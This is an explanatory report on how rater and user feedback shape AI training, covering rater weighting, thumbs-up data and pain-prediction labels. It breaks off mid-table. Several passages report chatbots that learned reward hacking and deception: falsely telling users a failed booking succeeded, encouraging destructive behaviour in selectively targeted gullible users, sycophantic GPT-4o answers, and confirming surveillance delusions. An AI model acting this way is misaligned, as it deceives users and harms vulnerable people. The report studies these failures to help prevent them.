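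Up to a fifth of the answers still changed between right and wrong when the language changed. If a model gets ten questions in 100 right only in Persian and another ten right only in English, its average is the same in both languages, but 20 of its answers depend on the language. The researchers tested each model only once in each language, so some of those answers might also have changed on a second run in the same language.

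### Speech recognition

People who speak to an AI system depend on speech recognition software, which turns their words into text. Developers usually measure its mistakes by word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "I did not take the blue tablet." If the software leaves out either "the" or "not", it makes one error in seven words, a rate of 14%, but leaving out "not" reverses her meaning in the record. A developer therefore needs to know which words the software gets wrong as well as how many.

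An average error rate can also hide differences between speakers. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The systems are now old and the study did not test foreign accents, so the figures do not show how well current software handles a Polish or Vietnamese accent, but they are a good reason to test each accent separately.

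Transcription errors can also hide complaints, as when the toy Gabbo misheard a sad child. The people whose speech the software transcribes worst are then the least likely to appear in the evidence that it needs fixing. Testing the software on a recording from each accent group, and comparing the result with a transcript by someone who knows the accent, would reveal these errors without waiting for complaints.

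### How agreement becomes a weight

Once raters have given their answers, a developer has to decide how far to trust each person. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a way to estimate the error rates of clinicians who assessed the same patients. Developers can use the same idea to combine raters' choices. For questions with two possible answers, a simplified version works as follows:

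1. Take the majority's choice on each question as the provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of questions on which he or she gave that answer.
3. Work out the right answers again, giving each rater's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The weight comes from how much a rater's vote changes the odds. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and raters make mistakes independently. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 votes for A 90% of the time when A is right and 10% of the time when B is right. Her vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so her vote adds the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. A vote from a rater with an accuracy of 0.55 adds only 0.20, and a vote from someone who clicks at random adds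 nothing.

Suppose that most raters on a project are fluent English speakers with an estimated accuracy of 0.9, while a smaller group of second-language speakers has an estimated accuracy of 0.55. On one question, ten people from the smaller group choose B because it uses plain words, and one fluent speaker chooses A. The votes for B have a total weight of 2.01 and the vote for A has a weight of 2.20, so A wins, with an estimated probability of about 55% that it is right. B would need an eleventh vote from the smaller group to win.

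The method infers accuracy largely from agreement with other people. Its weighting of the ten is reasonable if they really are right only 55% of the time, but they would get the same weight if they made no mistakes and had a different preference from the majority on 45 questions in 100.

Raters who agree with the majority less than half the time get negative weights. An estimated accuracy of 0.4 gives a weight of −0.41, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A. This can help if a rater is pressing the wrong button because he misread the instructions. But if he needs different answers from most people, the developer is training the model to do the opposite of what he asked.

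The method works best when a question has one right answer, such as which word a speaker said in a recording. It works less well for questions like "Which answer helps you more?", because the right answer can differ from person to person.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Developers do need some way to identify worthless ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a rater who saw the same exchange three times, in which a user typed "Hello" and the model asked how it could help. The rater scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rater saw a reply that only repeated the user's question and scored it 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. A model could probably learn little from such scores.

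They studied PRISM, in which people scored models' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases, mostly because the exchange was a greeting or a simple factual answer. Their estimates of how common such contradictions are in PRISM range from 20% to 55%, depending on which pairs of answers they count.

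Contradicting oneself is different from disagreeing with others. Repeated questions can tell the two apart, but a filter based on agreement cannot.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also gave higher harm scores, by about 13 points out of 100. Filtering can therefore make a model stricter as well as clean the data.

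But this filter compared scores for different requests, not repeated ones. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's scores. Suppose one privacy request asks how to hide your own phone number, and another asks how to find a stranger's address. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 is drawing a sensible distinction, but she looks less consistent than a rater who scores both 95. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

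The 18.6% figure seems to add two separate counts together. In the detailed results, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms requests (about 11%) when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Each simulated vote used only five people, so chance may account for some of the changes. Comparing these results with votes from a randomly chosen half would show how many. Even 11% is enough to matter in a safety dataset, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

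### Fatigue and a second language

A filter based on repeated questions could still be unfair to second-language speakers if reading in English makes their answers less stable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income, race and politics predicted very little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. They did not list language among these traits, so their result does not show whether it affects consistency.

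In one of their examples, a rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore the alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". The researchers concluded that the rater had responded to the wording and not the meaning. That is plausible, but someone who did not know the word "suppressing" might have made the same mistake, and nothing is known about this rater's English. A test that rewords questions to check consistency may therefore partly measure vocabulary.

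Fatigue could make raters' judgements more random or shift them in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress during rating work may gradually change which answers people reward. If everyone on a project works under the same pressure, their judgements may shift together, and checking whether they agree will not reveal the shift. For example, tired raters might all start to choose the shorter answer. The researchers have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results yet.

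A developer could measure the effects of language and fatigue with bilingual raters. Each would judge some pairs of answers twice in English and others twice in their first language, half of them early in a shift and half late. If the second judgement matches the first less often in English, language is part of the problem. If it matches less often late in the shift in both languages, shorter shifts would help everyone. If the judgements still match often but raters' choices drift in the same direction, agreement checks would miss the change.

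### Fairer quality checks

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of questions, with at least 20 other questions between the two showings, so that each rater sees at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer should swap the order of the two answers the second time, to catch raters who always choose the one on the left.

The table shows what such a check would find for five imaginary raters if the attentive raters pick the answer they prefer 95% of the time and the struggling reader does so 70% of the time.

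| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Makes the same choice again | Same, with the order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with the majority's needs | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Attentive, with different needs on 45% of questions | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| Shares the majority's needs but struggles with the English | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand answer | 50% | 100% | 0% |

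Over 20 repeats, the attentive dissenter would make the same choice about 18 times and the random clicker about 10 times, so the developer could usually tell them apart. The struggling reader would make the same choice only 11 or 12 times, too few to distinguish them reliably from the random clicker. Repeated questions therefore protect people who have different needs but read easily, and give much less protection to people who find the reading hard.

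A screening test in the rater's own language can help with the second problem. If she repeats 90% of her choices in Vietnamese but only 58% in English, she is paying attention and the English is the obstacle. The developer can then give her the instructions in Vietnamese, allow more time at the same hourly pay, and let her explain her choices in Vietnamese. It should not automatically translate the answers she is rating, because if the product will answer users in English, her difficulty with the English may be what the developer needs to know.

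Developers can also calculate agreement within groups. Suppose a project asks 100 raters to compare technical answers with plain ones. Eighty are fluent speakers who choose the technical answer 90% of the time, and 20 are second-language speakers who choose the plain one 90% of the time. Measured against the overall majority, the second-language speakers have an accuracy of 0.1 and a weight of −2.20, so their votes for plain answers count in favour of technical ones. If each rater is compared with their own group instead, all 100 have an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20. Raters in either group who click at random would still be identifiable by their accuracy of about 0.5.

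This requires raters to state their first language, and each language group must be large enough for its majority view to be meaningful. In a group of three Vietnamese speakers, two careless raters could make the third look unreliable. People who share a first language may also have quite different needs, so the check reduces the risk of discarding a sound minority view but cannot eliminate that risk. How much the smaller group's preferences should count in training is a separate decision.

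Some raters give unstable answers because they have no preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest offering an "unsure" option and not penalising people who use it. They also advise looking at flagged raters' answers before excluding anyone. A project manager could ask a flagged rater to explain three of her choices in whichever language she prefers. If she says she chose B because she had to look up two words in A, she has reported a problem that the fluent raters had no reason to notice.

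## Training chatbots on thumbs up and thumbs down from vulnerable users

A project manager can ask a paid rater to explain her choices, but once a chatbot is in use, its developer depends largely on what users choose to report, and few of them rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 messages that 372 software developers at Google sent to the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks, in about 6,300 conversations. The developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about 200 replies, equal to 0.6% of the messages, and these ratings appeared in 2% of the conversations.

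The study covered professionals using their employer's own tool and left out anyone who had sent it ten requests or fewer. People who are confused, frightened or very young may well rate responses even less often. Privacy concerns may also discourage people from rating. Anthropic says that pressing either button on Claude.ai anonymously shares the full text of the conversation with the company. A woman who has just described her husband's temper has good reason not to press either button.

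### Feedback without a button

Developers can also infer what users think from what they do next, which is known as implicit feedback. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all messages sounded negative and 1% positive, so this method found a signal about 13 times as often as the buttons did. Two people checked a sample, and the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The model often labeled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers added a step to set them aside. They acknowledge that a correct answer may annoy a user who does not understand it.

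Actions are even harder to interpret than tone. Suppose a woman with memory loss asks what time her daughter is coming, gets the right answer, and asks again five minutes later. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses a classification that counts repeating or rephrasing a request as negative feedback. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta who were improving chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, used nearly the opposite rule. They took another message within ten minutes as a sign that the last reply was engaging and satisfactory.

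Counting the woman's second question as a complaint would train the model to change an answer that was already right, while counting it as satisfaction would favour replies that leave her unsure enough to ask again. When the earlier answer was correct and the user does not refer to it, it is safest to leave the repeated question out of training. But she may also have asked again because the answer was too long or the print too small, so the chatbot could sometimes ask whether its last answer was clear. Closing the window is just as ambiguous, since the user may have found what she needed or given up.

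Nie and colleagues also found problems with thumbs-up data. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs up favoured long answers over questions. That would hurt people who struggle to explain what they want, including many second-language speakers. Users also tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, which rewarded flattery. Meta's engineers concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help select examples. They were still trying to increase engagement, and by that measure a lonely user who cannot stop chatting is a success.

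### Training on simulated users

Persuading more vulnerable users to rate would not solve everything, because people sometimes approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains on such approval. Language models played the users. The chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Each round of the experiment had three steps:

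1. The chatbot talked to a large number of simulated users, who rated its replies.
2. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down.
3. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely, then started again with the new version.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad. It suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because users, unlike raters in RLHF, rarely compare two answers to the same question.

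Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users described a personal problem and wanted encouragement to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it.

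In those first tests, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made most of the users with personal problems reward good advice instead. They called the rest "gameable" because harmful replies could still win their approval. Short background descriptions hinted that the gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so the chatbot could use other clues to tell the groups apart.

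Training on approval can reward a chatbot for harmfully encouraging a few users even when most users prefer honest advice. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 79.0% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6%. A chatbot that encourages only the 2% and is honest with everyone else gets the most, 80.2%. The developer sees approval rise by 1.2 percentage points and has no obvious reason to investigate.

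The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on published tests for flattery and toxic language, so those tests did not reveal the problem either.

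### What the simulation leaves open

The simulated users followed instructions about what to reward, so the experiment cannot measure how many real people would approve of encouragement to take drugs, and 2% is not an estimate of that number. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, whereas a real user may come to depend on a chatbot over months. The models were small by current standards, although larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users because it would have been very expensive and possibly unethical.

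The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies and the model can recognise those users, training on approval can produce a chatbot that harms them in particular. Training on ratings from paid raters is somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, while a chatbot that remembers its users has a great deal.

Later work has involved real people, but not this exact test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, reports manipulation experiments with participants in the United States, Britain and India, but the models were not trained on those participants' ratings. The closest real-world evidence comes from a product update that went wrong and an analysis of ordinary conversations.

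### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company saw the problem by 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

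OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent data, and had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as an extra reward signal in training. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse. This account is plausible, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI also did not report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the episode supports only part of what Williams and colleagues found.

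Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test results and user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' remarks were vague but deserved more weight, which shows that reports can be discounted even when the people making them have no obvious disadvantage.

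OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user ratings were good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. The trial could catch problems sooner, but its volunteers are likely to be confident, interested users. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

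### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They also looked for signs that it had, such as a user expressing regret.

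Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table shows how often severe cases occurred and compares users' ratings with the average share of thumbs up in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations.

| Type | Example | Severe potential | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs of actual harm |
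|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that colleagues are spying on her | About 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgements | A user lets Claude decide whether he is a good person | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Distorted actions | A user sends her partner a message that Claude wrote | About 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

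About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential seemed to turn into harm. This may be partly because people in a crisis probably talk more about relationships and health, where the potential was relatively high for users in general. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential.

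The classifications are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The users' ratings are consistent with the worry about training on approval. People tended to like these conversations at the time, and those who had adopted false beliefs continued to like them. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs that they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. The method partly explains this drop, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The researchers also grouped conversations by type of distortion, not by the user's vulnerability, so their comparison does not show that vulnerable users in particular reward harmful answers.

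Anthropic warns that users who rate conversations may not be typical, and that they probably over-report very good and very bad ones. Such selection could inflate approval. Suppose Claude confirms a false suspicion for 1,000 people, of whom 600 stay pleased and 400 later regret the conversation. If 5% of the pleased users press thumbs up, but only 1% of the others come back to press thumbs down, Anthropic receives 30 positive ratings and four negative ones. Approval appears to be 88%, although only 60% of the users stayed pleased.

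Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones. This is more reassuring than the results for raw thumbs ratings, but a developer who wants to protect users' judgement would need a reward model that reduces that share.

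### What users notice and automated judges miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give developers a good reason not to respond to all this by ignoring users and having another language model judge the answers. They took real conversations in which a user had pointed out a problem, then asked a model to improve the answer, either with or without seeing the user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models they tested, fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the comment and 26% without it.

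They then looked at cases where only the answer informed by the user's comment had fixed the problem. An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly preferred that answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Ties counted as mistakes, so 50% is not the chance level. The judge appeared to overrate improvements in style.

These percentages are uncertain because they depend on another automated check of whether an answer had fixed the problem, and on real conversations that check agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24). It was much more reliable on errors that the researchers had planted (a kappa of 0.81). On those planted errors, the judge was right in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. User comments therefore seem to contain information that automated judges miss, though the exact amount is unclear.

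However, the study left out positive feedback. It gives developers a reason to take a thumbs down seriously, while the evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about treating a thumbs up as proof of a good answer. Similarly, when patients were asked about Oxevision, a refusal was stronger evidence than agreement.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed comments that they thought should not apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Only 47.9% of the comments remained. This filtering is sensible when training a single model for all users, but it could also remove requests for shorter words. A developer could keep the removed comments and check whether many people with similar needs had made the same request.

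### Asking again later

If approval is misleading because people give it too early, a developer can ask them again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts users to rate a conversation when it ends and again when a related email arrives, such as a hotel confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

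The study is too small to show how often people change their minds. All eight participants were under 35, most of the conversations were about homework, and the fall in trust only just reached statistical significance. But the second questionnaire could help people with memory loss, because it shows the original question and answer along with a summary of what the user has done since. The email trigger would be less useful to them, because decisions such as leaving a partner on a chatbot's advice don't produce a confirmation email.

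Developers can also measure outcomes directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers and scored each purchase as follows:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature the shopper needed
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and a shopper pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K screens. When the simulated shoppers rated the advice after seeing what they had bought, both satisfaction and the score rose. The chatbot trained on these later ratings also did better in a study with human participants.

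Some outcomes in care are easy to check, such as whether a resident got to her hospital appointment. Advice about a marriage is much harder to score, and whoever chooses the measure also decides what counts as a good life. Asking users to rate advice later can also miss errors, since people who still believe something false will probably approve of it again. Delayed ratings are therefore best for advice whose results the user can see, and false beliefs need an independent check of the facts.

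### Auditing by type of user

Overall ratings can hide harm to a small group, so an auditor has to examine vulnerable users separately. If one conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about three. Even 90,000 conversations would contain only about 300, and if users rate 2% of those, the auditor would have about six ratings. Giving these ratings more weight can correct for unequal response rates, but it would reinforce harmful answers if users rated them highly.

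A more efficient test is to send a chatbot the same request from two invented users, one who seems independent and one who seems to rely on it heavily, and compare the advice. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to show how their trained chatbot changed its replies. The requests should resemble the conversations used in training, because general safety tests missed the problem. Outside auditors rarely have access to those conversations, but in spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations using its privacy-preserving analysis tool. An auditor could use the same arrangement to compare advice given to people in crisis with advice given to others.

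Finding vulnerable users means having software read private conversations for signs of illness or distress. The auditor should report results only for groups, and the company should not label anyone's account. Volunteers who describe their own needs would be better able to answer detailed questions, although they would not represent everyone.

### When approval conflicts with a person's interests

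Suppose a care home resident gives a thumbs up to a chatbot that compliments her singing. Her rating is good evidence that she enjoyed the compliment, and nobody has a good reason to overrule it. Another resident gives a thumbs up to a chatbot that agreed he could stop taking his heart tablets. His rating is equally good evidence that he liked the answer, but it is almost no evidence of whether stopping is safe, so a developer who refuses to reward that answer is not discounting his report.

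A developer would be discounting vulnerable users if it ignored their opinions of a chatbot's tone, or threw out approval only from people it had classed as vulnerable. The users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial were not chosen for being vulnerable, and their approval was also misleading. The fair rule is to treat anyone's thumbs up as evidence that they liked the answer, and to check by other means whether the answer was true and safe.

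Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED". If a developer responded by training the model to treat every such story as a delusion, the model would wrongly dismiss a patient who was describing Oxevision, a camera system that some psychiatric wards use to monitor patients. The chatbot can instead say that it doesn't know whether the story is true, and ask what the user has seen.

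Letting a company or its model decide what is good for someone is also risky. When Williams and colleagues had their trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system that replaces a person's values with its own can disempower that person, even when it is meant to help. They make an exception for acute crises, where they think immediate safety should come first.

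Another option is to train a model on each person's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports this approach but warns that such a model could exploit a user's emotional vulnerabilities or gradually change what the user wants. The user's ratings alone would not reveal the change, because the user would approve of the result.

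A user's own later judgement is usually a better guide than an earlier thumbs up. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". A developer who gives that regret more weight than the original rating is still listening to the user. Someone with memory loss may not remember the conversation well enough to judge it later, but she can say what matters to her in general, and an adviser or carer can help her record it.

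The man with the heart tablets should also be able to argue with the chatbot. It should tell him plainly that it disagrees, explain the danger and suggest that he call his pharmacist. If he presses thumbs down, someone should still read the conversation, because he may be objecting to being lectured, or the tablets may be making him dizzy.

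## Pain as a training label: patients' own reports and observers' scores

Software learns to recognise pain from examples labelled with the answers it should predict. The label can come from the person in pain or from an observer. An influential study of knee X-rays used patients' own reports. Pain tools for people with dementia mostly depend on observers, because many of the people who need them cannot say that something hurts.

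### A network trained on patients' pain scores

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on features such as bony growths and a narrowed gap between the bones. The scale dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British patients. It predicts pain poorly. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) found severe pain in some knees graded 0 and no pain in some graded 4.

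In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. Researchers had usually attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress, in which case psychological support might help more than surgery. But the grade could also leave out damage that causes pain.

Emma Pierson and colleagues tested that possibility in 2021 by training a neural network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. They used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that X-rayed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants also answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). Of the 4,172 people with usable data, the team trained the network on 2,877 and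 tested it on the other 1,295.

The network received only the X-ray. During training, the researchers adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible:

error = (reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × (sum of squared errors on 19 X-ray features)

The 19 features were the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 18 others that radiologists record, and λ sets their weight. Radiologists' readings therefore helped to train the network, but its main target was the patient's own score.

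In the test group, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity could explain, the researchers fitted the following equation:

pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between Black patients and others whose knees have the same severity.

| Severity measure in the equation | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the gap explained | 95% confidence interval |
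|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% | 3% to 16% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% | 33% to 56% |

The network also explained more of the gap in pain between richer and poorer patients (32% versus 16%) and between patients with and without a degree (30% versus 8%).

According to National Academies slides on the study, if software can predict pain from a picture of the knee, the pain is in the knee. The network did more than refine the old scale. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, the two agreed on only 49% of knees. Together, the 19 features that radiologists scored accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions, so the rest came from something else in the image.

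Nobody yet knows what that was, but it may have been damage to cartilage or to the meniscus, the pad between the bones. In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to infer both kinds of damage from ordinary X-rays.

### Other explanations for the 43%

The reasoning on the slides fails if the network was using something other than the knee. Suppose X-rays contained a clue to a patient's race, and a network predicted 10.6 points more pain for every Black patient. Its predictions would explain the whole gap without the network having detected any knee problems.

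Pierson and colleagues' network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone and within each of the other groups they compared. It must therefore have detected more than race, but race could still account for part of the 43%.

A version of the network trained without any Black patients gives a more cautious estimate, because it could not have learned to associate signs of being Black with higher pain scores. It explained roughly 21% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large groups that included Black patients explained about 44% on average, or 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues attribute the improvement to more diverse training data. They may well be right, since a network can learn little about a kind of damage that is rare in its training data, but racial clues could also have contributed.

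Networks can also rely on differences between clinics. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes researchers who used the same collection of X-rays to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did surprisingly well by using clues such as differences in X-ray equipment, and when the researchers removed one clue, the networks used another.

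Pierson and colleagues had partly guarded against this by training the network on four of the five clinics and testing it on the fifth. Averaged over the five possible test clinics, the network explained 31% of the racial gap and the standard grade explained 7%. The grade probably misses real features of the knee, but 43% may overstate how much of the racial gap those features explain.

### Follow-up studies of knee pain

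Brandon Hill and Peter Schilling, two of the researchers behind the beer experiment, had earlier trained their own network to predict pain (Hill and colleagues, 2023). It explained 14% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 16% for Pierson's network and 10% for the radiologist's grade in Pierson's study. It also identified 404 of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, but at a similar pain threshold it wrongly flagged 39% of the less painful knees.

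The network was much worse at detecting severe pain. Hill and colleagues report 96% accuracy for scores below 50, but with its standard settings the network detected only 4 of the 472 knees with that much pain. Classifying every knee as free of severe pain would have been just as accurate, because so few knees had scores that low.

Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021) also predicted patients' pain, this time from MRI scans, in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*. Their network would correctly pick the more painful of two knees about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Both teams again used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, so their results do not show that the method works on other patients. Hill and colleagues did not compare racial groups either.

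Evidence from a different health system, Emory in Atlanta, supports the pattern that prompted the 2021 study. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) used software to sort 20,030 Emory patients into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the group whose pain was out of proportion to their X-rays, and 29% and 31% of the other two. In the group with disproportionate pain, 55% had had a knee replacement at some point, compared with 85% in the group with the most damage visible on X-rays, whose typical pain score was half as high.

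That study did not test the 2021 network, but its data could be used to do so. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) links X-rays with pain scores, but 13,523 of its 33,553 patients with knee osteoarthritis had no knee pain score within 90 days of their X-ray. Hospitals routinely keep radiologists' readings, so it is tempting to train on those instead.

### When software disagrees with the patient

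The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that considers a knee for replacement if the patient reports pain beyond a set level and the X-ray looks severe. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% when severity was judged by the radiologist's grade to 22% when it was judged by the network's prediction. The simulation does not show that the extra patients would benefit from an operation.

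*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the network as a way to remedy unfair treatment, whereas earlier algorithms mostly detected it. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends training on outcomes such as reported pain instead of just copying clinicians. That is good advice, but the article goes too far in saying that the network "eliminated" racial disparities in X-ray assessment, since more than half of the gap in pain remained.

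A doctor should not use such a network to check whether a patient is telling the truth. It left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained, so it will often predict little pain for someone who has a lot. An insurer that refused treatment whenever the X-ray score was low would be using a tool trained on patients' reports to discount what patients say.

### Scoring pain by observation

Patients who cannot describe their pain may not be treated for it. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites a review of long-term care in which dementia was the diagnosis most often linked to lower prescribing of painkillers. It also cites Australian data in which 65.6% of people referred for behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia were in pain. If staff attribute the behaviour to dementia, they may give an antipsychotic to someone who needs a painkiller.

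Observation scales list the signs staff should look for. Two of the best known are PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia) and the Abbey Pain Scale.

| Item | PAINAD, 0 to 2 points each | Abbey, 0 to 3 points each |
|---|---|---|
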